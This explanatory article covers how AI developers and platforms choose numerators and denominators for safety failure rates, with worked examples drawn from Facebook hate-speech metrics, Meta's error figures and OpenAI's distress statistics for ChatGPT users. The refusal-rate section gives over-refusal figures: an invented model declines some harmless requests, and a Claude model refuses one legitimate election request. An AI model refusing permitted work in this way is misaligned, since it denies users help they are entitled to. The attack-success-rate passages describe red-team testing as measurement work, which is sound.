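# Which denominators AI developers choose when they report safety failure rates

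## How a safety failure rate is put together

A safety failure rate is the number of times an AI system or online platform did something its developer's rules forbid (the numerator), divided by some larger total (the denominator). Examples of failures include a chatbot explaining how to build a weapon and a social network showing its users hate speech that it bans. Companies publish these rates to show customers, regulators and researchers how safe a product is, and they usually decide for themselves what to count in the numerator and denominator. That choice alone can change the published rate a thousandfold.

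In a hypothetical week, 100,000 people hold 1,000,000 conversations with a company's chatbot. Users ask for something harmful in 1,000 of those conversations, and the model complies in 100 of those 1,000, each time for a different user. The company catches 40 of these failures, 38 through its software before anyone complains and 2 through user reports. The company could truthfully publish any of five figures for that week.

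| Published figure | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of conversations | 100 ÷ 1,000,000 | How common are failures in everything the service does? |
| 0.1% of users | 100 ÷ 100,000 | How many of its users got a harmful answer this week? |
| 10% of harmful requests | 100 ÷ 1,000 | How often does someone who asks for harm get it? |
| 40% caught | 40 ÷ 100 | How much of the harm does the company notice? |
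| 95% of catches made by software | 38 ÷ 40 | How little does the company depend on user reports? |

A regulator worried about determined criminals needs the 10% figure. The 0.01% figure is close to useless for that purpose, because almost all of the million conversations are about recipes and homework. Someone who wants to know how much harm the service spreads overall needs the 0.01% figure instead. Real companies have published figures that contrast in the same way, including Facebook (2021) on hate speech and the AI company Anthropic (2026) on attacks against its Claude models.

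### The choices behind a rate

The count of 100 depends on what the company treats as a failure. Suppose the model gave a vague or partial answer to another 60 harmful requests. A stricter definition would include them, raising the rate per harmful request from 10% to 16%. A definition can also be too broad. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" test prompts and found requests that no reasonable reading of the developers' usage policies would forbid, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that gave the tips would still have been counted as failing.

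The failure rate also depends on the unit counted. A chatbot company can count messages, conversations or people, and a social network can count posts or views of posts. Facebook (2019) argued for counting views, reasoning that content does harm by being seen, and compared the resulting rate to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Facebook samples views, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one.

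The next component is the population, meaning everything the company counts in the total. If the invented service leaves out 500,000 conversations that ended after a greeting, the same 100 failures produce a rate of 0.02% instead of 0.01%. The exclusion may still be sensible, since a greeting gives the model no real chance to fail.

How the company picks its cases can matter far more. A random sample of production traffic (real use of the released model) would put the rate near 0.01%. A test on the 1,000 harmful requests gives 10%. A test on only the 100 requests that worked gives 100%, if the model answers them as it did before. Developers have good reason to test on hard prompts, because ordinary traffic contains so few failures to learn from, but the results can mislead readers who apply them to ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two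 public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A test that finds no failures on such prompts does not set an upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless someone can show how the test prompts relate to real queries.

A longer time window doesn't change the rate per conversation but can raise the rate per user. If 100 out of 100,000 users get a harmful answer each week, and they are different people every week, then 5,200 users, or 5.2%, have had one after a year. If they are the same 100 people every week, the yearly rate is still 0.1%. The weekly rate is 0.1% in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

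The company must also decide whether to test the model alone or together with the filters and other safeguards around it. If the software that made the 38 catches blocks those answers before the user sees them, the model alone fails on 10% of harmful requests and the whole product fails on 6.2%. Both figures are useful. In most of its tests of agents (AI systems that take actions on a computer), Anthropic measures the model without the extra safeguards, so those results may overstate what an attacker could achieve against the finished product.

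Each response then needs a judge, which at this scale is often another AI model. When failures are rare, small judging errors greatly distort the rate. A judge that recognises 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would flag 90 real failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations over the invented week. The company would then report a rate of 0.109%, eleven times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes measurement at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, gives a correction. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then divides the result by the difference between the judge's hit rate and its false-alarm rate. In this example, (0.109% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) gives the true rate of 0.01%. In daily use, the Pinterest team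 prefers to leave its main figure uncorrected and monitor the judge's errors separately.

A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one system, the judge mistakes successes for failures more often than it misses failures, so the measured failure rate is 60%. On the other it does the reverse, and the measured rate is 46%. Measured rates can also change when human reviewers label differently. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured share of Instagram views that were of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and workflows for the reviewers who label its samples.

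### The names of the rates

Prevalence is the share of everything seen or produced that breaks the rules. For the invented service it is 0.01%. Social networks usually count views, and Dobi and colleagues define prevalence for one policy on one day as

prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ ÷ Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. Imagine a platform with 100 posts, one of them banned. If every post gets 10 views, prevalence is 1%. If the banned post gets 1,000 views and the rest still get 10 each, prevalence is about 50%, though the platform holds no more banned posts than before. The Pinterest team estimates the figure from random samples because user reports leave too much out: people under-report many harms, and some never report content that they went looking for.

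Meta's *Proactive rate* defines the proactive rate as the number of items the company found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by all the items it acted on. For the invented service, this is 38 out of 40, or 95%. The rate leaves out the 60 failures that nobody caught, a gap that Meta acknowledges. It can also rise as protection gets worse. If users stop sending reports, the company catches 38 failures instead of 40, but its proactive rate rises to 100%.

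Recall is the share of all real violations that the company caught, here 40%. It is harder to obtain because the company has to estimate how many violations it missed. Precision is the share of everything the company flagged or removed that really was a violation. If the company in this invented example flagged 50 conversations and 10 of them were harmless, its precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

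Meta's *Precision* describes how the company estimates this rate by having people relabel samples of the content it acted on. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It also reported mistaken removals using two denominators. They made up about 1 in 10 removals and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all the pieces of content that people produced.

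Developers and researchers report an attack success rate for tests in which someone tries to make a model misbehave. If 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests succeed and each request counts as an attack, the rate is 10%. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, since studies generally count the share of attack goals that someone achieved, however many attempts it took. If the 1,000 requests were five attempts at each of 200 goals, and each of the 100 successes achieved a different goal, the attack success rate would be 50%.

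The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model or its filters decline. If the model refused every harmful request that it did not fulfil, it refused 90% of the harmful requests. If it also refused 1,998 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, its over-refusal rate was 0.2%, but those conversations made up more than two-thirds of the week's refusals. Some developers instead report a safe completion rate, the share of test responses that do not break the developer's policy. This rate would be 90% on the harmful requests and 99.99% on a test set that mirrored the whole week's traffic.

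### Arithmetic for reading a rate

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the invented service's rate of 10%, an attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. At 1% per try, the chance is 63% for a hundred tries, and Chouldechova and colleagues calculate 98% for 392 tries.

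The formula takes the probability for a single request, so using an average over many requests can give a badly wrong result. The service's 10% might mean that every harmful request works one time in ten, or that 100 of the requests always work and 900 never do. In the second case, trying each request ten times still succeeds on only 10% of them. Developers who want to publish success within k tries (the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds) therefore have to run the repeated attempts.

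When a test finds no failures, a different calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial showed, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thoroughly anyone looked for those effects.

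Anthropic tested its model Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 harmful requests about elections, and the model answered every one safely. By the rule of three, that result still allows a failure rate of up to about 1% on requests of that kind. (The model also refused one of 300 legitimate election requests, or 0.33%.) The invented company would have the same problem if it randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from its week. It would have a 37% chance of finding no failures, and it could then claim only that the rate was below 0.03%, which is three times the real rate.

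Both formulas assume independent trials, and many tests break that assumption. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts. That is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful. Users would care about that rate, because they receive individual answers. Using 1,640 as n in the rule of three would also be wrong, because five answers to one prompt tend to be similar. Kaur also counts a hundred probes from one expert as a single trial if each builds on the last.

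Developers also choose whether to report a change over time in relative or absolute terms. Say that next week the invented model complies with 50 of 1,000 harmful requests. The rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, which is a relative fall of 50% and an absolute fall of 5 percentage points. Per conversation, the relative fall is still 50%, but the absolute fall is only 0.005 percentage points. Because a relative change is the same whatever the denominator, it is useful for tracking progress but not for judging size. Meta reported that violent and graphic content on Facebook had fallen from 0.19–0.20% of views to 0.15–0.16%. Since it gave both the earlier and later rates, readers can work out that this is a drop of about a fifth, or 0.04 percentage points.

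### Transparency reports and system cards

Platforms publish their rates in regular transparency reports, which they write themselves. The reports cover rule-breaking content and what the platform did about it. Meta's *Sharing results* describes the company's reports as a way for outsiders to review its enforcement decisions and judge its performance. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish such reports, and Meta organises its EU report on Facebook by the relevant articles of that law.

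AI developers publish a system card, also called a model card, when they release a model. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), for instance, describes the model's capabilities and reports its safety evaluations. California now requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a "transparency report" with each new one, and a system card can serve as that report, according to the statute reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of AGORA's archive of AI laws. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but the law does not specify how to calculate a rate.

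Outsiders can check only part of what a system card contains. Simula, a research centre, compared cards by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results depend on internal tools or settings that nobody else can use, and that similar practices are common across the industry. Developers also often leave out the exact counts behind a rate. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harm.

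## Facebook: hate speech found, removed and seen

Facebook bans hate speech, which it defined in 2020 as a direct attack on people over characteristics such as race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. By late 2021, the public had seen three figures for how well the company enforced that ban. Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found about 97% before any user complained. It also reported that hate speech made up about 0.05% of content views. The press then reported an internal estimate, from documents leaked by former product manager Frances Haugen, that Facebook removed only 3 to 5% of hate speech.

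These figures can all be true because they have different denominators. The 97% is a share of removals, the 0.05% is a share of everything people viewed, and the 3 to 5% is a share of the hate speech on Facebook.

Facebook published its proactive rate for hate speech before it published prevalence. The proactive rate was 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017. In *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection*, chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer reported that it had risen to 80.5% in late 2019, 94% in the third quarter of 2020 and 97% in the fourth. He said technologies of such scale rarely improve at this pace. Facebook's first prevalence figure for hate speech came in late 2020, when product manager Arcadiy Kantor estimated in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* that it made up 0.10 to 0.11% of views between July and September.

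### How all three can be true

On a hypothetical smaller platform, people view content 100 million times in a month. Users post 25,000 hateful items, and each is viewed twice, for a total of 50,000 views. The platform removes 1,000 of the items. Its software finds 970 of those before anyone complains, and users report the other 30.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 970 ÷ 1,000 removed items | 97% |
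| Share of hateful items that software found and the platform removed | 970 ÷ 25,000 hateful items | 3.9% |
| Prevalence | 50,000 ÷ 100,000,000 views | 0.05% |

This platform leaves up 24,000 hateful items, but its proactive rate would be 97% whether it left up 24 or 24 million. Prevalence does depend on what stays up, but it is very low here mainly because people view so much other content.

Even careful readers can mistake prevalence, which is a share of views, for a share of content. Axios, in *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform*, described it as the problematic content that Facebook fails to catch compared with the amount that people report and it removes. On that definition, a prevalence of 0.1% beside the quarter's 22.1 million removals would mean that Facebook had missed only about 22,000 pieces of hate speech and caught 99.9% of the total, which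 a share of views can't show.

### What moves the proactive rate

The proactive rate divides the violations Facebook found itself by all the violations it acted on, so it leaves out any that Facebook missed. Meta, Facebook's parent company, adds that the rate doesn't reflect how long detection took or how many people saw an item before it was detected.

The company also explains how outside events can move the rate. If spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link and the software recognises the link, the proactive rate goes up during the attack and down afterwards, though the software is no better or worse than before. The rate might also fall when user reporting improves. On the imaginary platform, the effects would look like this:

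| What changes | Found by software first | Reported by users first | Proactive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 970 | 30 | 97% |
| User reports lead to half as many removals | 970 | 15 | 98.5% |
| Software catches 9,000 copies of one hateful message | 9,970 | 30 | 99.7% |
| Better reporting tools lead to 500 extra removals | 970 | 530 | 64.7% |

Only the last change helps remove more of the hate speech people were already posting, and it lowers the rate by a third.

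Meta's counting rules also affect its figures. If someone reports a Facebook page and a moderator finds banned posts on it, Meta counts those posts as proactive finds unless users had reported them individually. Meta does not count content it blocks before publication. If Facebook removes a whole post with four photos, that counts as five items, one for the post and one for each photo.

Something like the second row of the table may have happened at Facebook. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2021 that, two years earlier, the company had cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to the start of the article, which Fox Business reprinted in *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, these changes made the technology appear more successful in the public statistics than it was.

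Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, Facebook's proactive rate rose from 94% to 97% and, according to Schroepfer, its hate speech removals rose from 22.1 million pieces to 26.9 million. These figures imply that removals that began with a user report fell from about 1.3 million to 0.8 million. Had they stayed at 1.3 million, the fourth-quarter rate would have been about 95%. By this rough estimate, the fall in user-reported removals accounts for more than half of the three-point rise, or about half if the third-quarter rate was nearer the 95% that Kantor gave. The proactive rate doesn't show why those removals fell. Software may have reached posts before users could report them, which would be real progress, but it could also be that fewer people complained or that the company acted on fewer complaints.

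### What the leaked estimate counted

According to the Journal's article, a senior engineer wrote in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts that generated just 2% of views of rule-breaking hate speech. The engineer doubted that Facebook could get past 10 to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another internal team put the figure at 3 to 5% of views. The same team estimated 0.6% for violence and incitement, which the article describes as a share of content, not views.

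So in the most detailed account available, the 3 to 5% is a share of views of hate speech. But the same article summarises the documents as showing that Facebook removes a low-single-digit percentage of the posts that break its rules. Many later accounts followed the summary or left out the unit. ITPro, in *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*, gave the figure as a share of posts, and dated the 23.6% proactive rate to 2016 instead of 2017. Engadget, in *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, wrote that Facebook could address 3 to 5% of hate speech. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes the title of a complaint that Haugen's lawyers sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The title contrasts "over 90%" proactive removal with the 3 to 5% of hate speech "actually removed".

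A share of posts can differ greatly from a share of views. Suppose one hateful item that the imaginary platform missed goes viral and gets 50,000 extra views. The software still finds 3.9% of hateful items, but those items now account for only 1.9% of hateful views. A reader who took the leaked figure as a share of posts could divide Facebook's 26.9 million removals by it and conclude that users had posted between 540 million and 900 million hateful items in three months. That calculation doesn't work if the figure is a share of views.

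Another problem with a share of views is that a post Facebook deletes before anyone sees it gets no views. If the team counted only actual views, Facebook could have deleted half of all hateful posts at upload and still scored 3 to 5%. The team may instead have estimated how many views the removed posts would have received. The Journal's wording fits both methods, which could give very different results. The wording also refers only to automated systems, so the estimate may leave out posts that people removed after a complaint.

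The leaked figure is still important. It is the closest thing to recall (the share of all real violations that the company caught) that the public has seen for hate speech on Facebook, and two teams working almost two years apart both estimated it in the low single digits. In the essay *Facebook Hides Its Hate Speech Problem*, Noah Giansiracusa argued that, contrary to the complaint, Facebook had not technically lied, but had deceived the public by promoting a meaningless proactive rate while closely guarding its takedown rate. The charge of deception is hard to reconcile with Facebook's own posts, which said plainly that the 97% was a share of removals. His objection to Facebook withholding the takedown rate is much stronger. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) acknowledges that the simplest way of estimating recall could be a disproportionate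 burden on companies, and proposes stratified sampling (drawing separate samples from different groups of content) to reduce that burden.

### Rosen's case for prevalence

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied to the Journal within hours. He agreed that the proactive rate leaves out what the company misses, and said that Facebook had consistently called prevalence its most important metric. By then prevalence had fallen to about 0.05%, about half its level nine months earlier.

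Rosen's main argument was that a removal rate ignores most of what the company does. Facebook removes a post automatically only when it is very confident that the post is hate speech, because a lower threshold would also catch people who describe or condemn abuse they have suffered. When it is less sure, it can show the post to fewer people, or stop recommending the accounts and groups that often share such material. The imaginary platform could do the same with the 24,000 hateful items it left up. If it halved their views, hateful views would fall from 50,000 to 26,000 and prevalence from 0.05% to 0.026%, without one extra removal. (The Journal reported that accounts whose posts Facebook merely demoted went unpunished.)

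Prevalence also covers more kinds of failure. It includes all four of the reasons Facebook gives for why people see banned content: the company finds it only after people have seen it, takes time to review it, reviews it and wrongly leaves it up, or never finds it. Facebook also rejected time to removal as its main measure. When the company published its first enforcement figures, its head of analytics, Alex Schultz, argued in *Hard Questions* (2018) that hate speech with a million views in 10 minutes is far worse than hate speech with 10 views in 30 minutes.

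Later figures support Rosen's preference. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) puts the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.02 to 0.03% in the last quarter of 2021, down about three-quarters from the third quarter of 2020. Over the same period, quarterly removals fell from 22.1 million to 17.4 million, but the proactive rate barely changed, rising from about 95% to 95.9%.

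### Where prevalence falls short

Prevalence can fall even when people see just as much hate speech. If users of the imaginary platform watched twice as much harmless video, total views would rise towards 200 million and prevalence would drop to about 0.025%, but users would still see hateful items 50,000 times. Growth in total views probably explains little of the fall that Rosen reported, because Facebook's views would have had to almost double in nine months to produce it. Over many years of growth, the effect could be much larger. Rosen gave only percentages, so readers could not tell how much of the fall came from fewer views of hate speech and how much from more views overall.

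A small percentage can also mean an enormous count. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, estimated that daily users of Facebook see more than half a trillion hateful posts a year. *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says* (Abril, 2020) reported the estimate as a challenge to Facebook's claim that the problem was minor. The estimate and the claim are compatible, because at a prevalence of 0.1%, half a trillion hateful views would be out of about 500 trillion views in total.

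Prevalence is a share of views, not a share of people as the headline on the Axios story implies. If everyone saw 1,000 items a week and each item had a 0.1% chance of being hate speech, about 63% of users would see some in a given week. If all the hate speech reached only 1% of users, each of them would see about 100 hateful items a week, a tenth of everything they saw, and the other 99% would see none. Prevalence is 0.1% in both cases. Facebook would need to publish a rate per user, or the distribution across users, to show which case is closer to the truth.

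The same problem applies to countries and languages. Engadget reported researchers' criticism that prevalence can mask the true amount of banned content because Facebook's automated systems are unreliable, especially outside English. This is partly right, because unreliable software would have left more hate speech up in the languages it handled badly, and a global average can hide that. But human reviewers labelled the samples behind the figure, so unreliable software would not in itself have hidden hate speech from the measurement. Meta also stated in 2022 that its measurement covered only the languages and parts of its platforms that together contributed more than 90% of views. If 10% of views were left out and hate speech were ten times as common in them, a measured prevalence of 0.05% would correspond to a true prevalence of 0.095%.

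Regional figures would help, but they would require much more labelling. With simple random sampling, Facebook would need about 1.6 million labelled views to estimate a prevalence near 0.1% to within 0.005 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It would need a sample of about that size for each country it wanted to measure as precisely. Stratified sampling, which Meta sometimes uses, reduces the number of views needed.

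Prevalence also counts every view of hate speech equally, regardless of harm, so a slur seen by a thousand strangers counts a thousand times as much as a threat seen only by its target. Schultz said the company's real concern was total impact, meaning the number of views multiplied by the harm of each view, but that Facebook could not quantify the harm. It used rough priorities to decide what to review first and left severity out of the published rate.

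The numerator depends on the company's rules and on the people who apply them. According to Meta, at least two reviewers label each sampled item and a third settles any disagreement. If they wrongly label one harmless view in 10,000 as hateful, a true prevalence of 0.05% is measured as 0.06%. Rule changes can also shift measured prevalence, even if users post exactly what they did before. By late 2020 Facebook had added Holocaust denial and some depictions of blackface to its definition of hate speech, which could raise prevalence. In 2025 it loosened some of its hate-speech rules, which could lower it. The 2020 and 2026 figures therefore use different definitions of hate speech.

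### What the outside reviewers examined

Rosen's reply also cited outside scrutiny by the Data Transparency Advisory Group, which Facebook had set up in 2018 to assess whether its metrics were accurate and meaningful. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale University chaired the group. Princeton SPIA (2019), the public affairs school, noted that the group's members were not Facebook employees but were paid, as is standard for such boards.

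Facebook gave the group confidential details of how it sampled, labelled and measured violations. Plumb (2019) summarised the results for the company in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. The group found that prevalence, the number of items acted on and the proactive rate were reasonable measures, and compared prevalence to how police forces measure crime. But the police also estimate the numbers of victims, offenders and unnoticed crimes, and the group recommended that Facebook add similar metrics. Its 15 recommendations included publishing the accuracy of enforcement and the prevalence of some violations by region. Facebook accepted some of them and called a few infeasible.

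The review mostly assessed design. The group judged Facebook's way of auditing its own decisions to be well designed "if executed as described", which left open whether Facebook was executing it that way. The review finished more than a year before Facebook published any prevalence figure for hate speech.

The accounting firm EY did check how Facebook carried out its measurements, but only for the last quarter of 2021, so its work doesn't cover the 97% or the 0.05%. Facebook had promised the audit in August 2020 and published the result in 2022. Vishwanath Sarang, a programme manager, repeated the company's view that "no company should grade its own homework" and explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned staff. Meta's own controls were fairly strict. Meta (2022) said it computed each metric at least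 twice by separate routes and investigated any difference above 0.1%.

EY concluded that Meta's controls were suitably designed and that it had stated its metrics fairly, according to Meta's own criteria. The firm gave no opinion on the enforcement policies or on how Meta identified and labelled content that broke them. It also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results. EY could therefore confirm that Meta had calculated its rates correctly, but Meta still decided what counted as hate speech and which denominator to use.

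### Mistaken removals since 2025

Companies can also fail by removing posts that break no rule, and doing so can raise their proactive rate. If the imaginary platform's software also deleted 1,000 harmless posts that nobody had reported, its proactive rate would rise from 97% to 98.5%.

For years, the closest public figure to an error rate was the number of posts that Meta restored. In the last quarter of 2021, it acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook and restored 293,000, or 1.7%. Restored posts include only the mistakes that someone noticed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) later estimated errors directly and found that one to two in every 10 removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting actions against large-scale spam attacks. That estimate covers all of Meta's rules, not just hate speech, but it suggests that restored posts were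 a poor guide to the error rate.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would concentrate its automated enforcement on illegal and severe violations and rely more on user reports for the rest. It also raised the confidence it required before removing a post. In May it reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. In August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% "on a weekly basis". Neither report gave the number of mistakes before or after, or made clear whether that number had fallen or only the share of removals that were mistakes.

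The number of wrongful removals can fall while the share of removals that are wrong stays the same. If 15% of a platform's removals are wrong and it halves its removals at the same accuracy, it will make half as many mistakes, but 15% of its removals will still be wrong. Social Media Today made this objection when the first-quarter figures came out, and SMEX, a digital-rights group, called the improvement a by-product of less proactive enforcement. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that more enforcement produces more wrongful removals even when accuracy stays the same, so less enforcement must produce fewer. The higher confidence thresholds probably made the remaining removals more accurate as well, but the US figures don't show by how much.

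Fewer removals can also mean that people see more banned content. Facebook's proactive rates fell in several policy areas in early 2025, as expected when a company relies more on user reports. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 0.20–0.21%, about three times the 2024 level. Meta attributed the latest increase to real-world events, and part of an earlier one to changes in how reviewers label samples, so the new enforcement policy can't account for all of the rise. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest increase, from 0.15–0.16%, as 0.05%, which means 0.05 percentage points, or about a third in relative terms.

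Meta first published global error figures in December 2025, more than six years after the advisory group recommended publishing accuracy. Its third-quarter error rates were about 1 in 10 removals and fewer than 1 in 1,000 pieces of content. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale cited Meta's counts of more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together that is 52.7 million in three months, or about 570,000 a day.

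These counts can be used to calculate one rate from the other. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so mistakes made up less than 10% and 13% of removals. Meta must therefore have removed at least 365 million items on Facebook and 125 million on Instagram. It described the total amount of content only as "hundreds of billions" of pieces, so the table uses two possible totals.

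| What the 52.7 million mistakes are divided by | Share removed by mistake |
|---|---|
| At least 490 million removals | At most 11% |
| 200 billion pieces of content | 0.026% |
| 500 billion pieces of content | 0.011% |

The published figures are consistent with each other, and "less than 0.1%" is a loose upper limit. The 11% is the relevant figure for someone whose post has just been removed. A rate closer to 0.026% is more useful to someone about to post, but that average may mislead them because it includes vast numbers of everyday comments that moderators were never likely to notice. People who write about racism or war probably run a higher risk.

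Dividing by all content also means that even a large increase in mistakes raises the rate by only a small fraction of a percentage point. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a brief period in the last quarter of 2025, yet the rate for the quarter was less than 0.1%. With 200 billion pieces of content, mistakes could have doubled for the entire quarter, to 105 million, and the rate would have been only 0.053%.

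In its latest figures, for the first half of 2026, Meta puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures don't show that the error rate has fallen since December 2024, when Meta estimated one or two mistakes in every 10 removals. The 2024 estimate left out action against large-scale spam attacks, while Meta's explanation of the newer figures includes spam. Spam accounts for hundreds of millions of removals a quarter on Facebook, and violence and incitement for fewer than 10 million. If Meta correctly removed 91% of 350 million spam posts but only 55% of 10 million posts for violence and incitement, its overall precision would still be 90%.

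Meta measures precision separately for different kinds of violation and uses the results to calculate its total number of mistakes, but it publishes precision only for all policies combined. That figure is on its *Cross-Policy Data* page, along with the total numbers of removals and wrongful removals. For what Meta now calls hateful conduct, its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists prevalence, the number of items acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts. It doesn't list recall or precision, so readers still can't tell what share of hate speech Meta removes or how often its hate speech removals are wrong.

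## ChatGPT: users in distress counted by person and by message

Facebook's prevalence rate measures a failure by the company, which showed people posts that it bans. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published rates that look similar but measure the state of ChatGPT's users. It estimated how many show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal intent, or heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and gave each estimate as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages.

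OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates only as percentages. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental* converts them into counts using OpenAI's totals of about 800 million users and 18 billion messages a week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Users | Share of messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
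| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The counts are approximate. If OpenAI rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percent, 0.01% could represent between 0.9 million and 2.7 million messages.

### Why the user rate is higher

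At 18 billion messages and 800 million users, the average user sends 22.5 messages a week. The 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania sent 1.8 million messages that showed those signs, or about 3.2 each. The two rates are therefore linked:

message rate = user rate × messages with signs per affected user ÷ messages per user

For psychosis and mania, that is 0.07% × 3.2 ÷ 22.5, or about 0.01%.

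Extra harmless messages lower the message rate, as extra video views lower Facebook's prevalence, but they don't change the user rate. ChatGPT's message total was growing quickly when OpenAI published its rates. The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Daily Messages Surge Sixfold* reported that daily messages rose nearly sixfold in about a year. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that people use the chatbot more often and for more kinds of tasks over time.

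Heavier use could raise the user rate, because someone who once opened ChatGPT only for homework and now talks to it every evening has more chances to mention a crisis. Over a year, the message rate could fall while the user rate rises, even if users' mental health stayed the same.

The user rate better indicates how many people may need help, but it doesn't reflect how much each of them writes. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. According to The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*, court documents show that he and ChatGPT mentioned suicide almost 1,300 times. He would count once in the user rate for any week when he showed explicit signs, the same as someone who sent only one message with such signs.

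### Two definitions of suicidal signs

The formula doesn't work for the suicide figures, because their numerators differ. The user rate covers people whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message rate covers messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and ideation includes thoughts of suicide without any plan. A message hinting that life no longer seems worth living could count towards the message rate without its sender counting towards the user rate.

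Dividing 9 million messages by 1.2 million users to get 7.5 messages each would be a mistake, because OpenAI used different definitions for the two counts. If the people who sent the 9 million messages averaged 3.2 each, as in the psychosis figures, there would be about 2.8 million of them, or 0.35% of weekly users, which is more than twice the published user rate. OpenAI didn't explain why it used two definitions. It may have wanted stronger evidence before counting a person than before counting a message, which would be reasonable, but readers can't compare the rates unless both use the same definition.

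Some news reports confused the units and categories further. DIGIT reported the 0.05% of messages as a share of conversations. If a typical conversation had eight messages and an affected one had two with suicidal signs, 0.05% of messages would correspond to 0.2% of conversations. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, which covers only psychosis and mania. Gizmodo added the three user rates and got a total of nearly three million people. But OpenAI had noted that some users show more than one kind of sign, so the total could be from 1.2 million to just under 3 million.

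### From distress to harmful replies

A user who writes about suicide counts towards these rates whether ChatGPT replies well or badly, so the rates might not change even if every reply were perfect. The same post also includes figures on the model's behaviour, but they have different denominators.

| Area | Replies that met OpenAI's standard on hard tests, before and after the update | Change in undesired replies compared with the older GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Estimated change in substandard replies in real use |
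|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | −39% | −65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | −52% | −65% |
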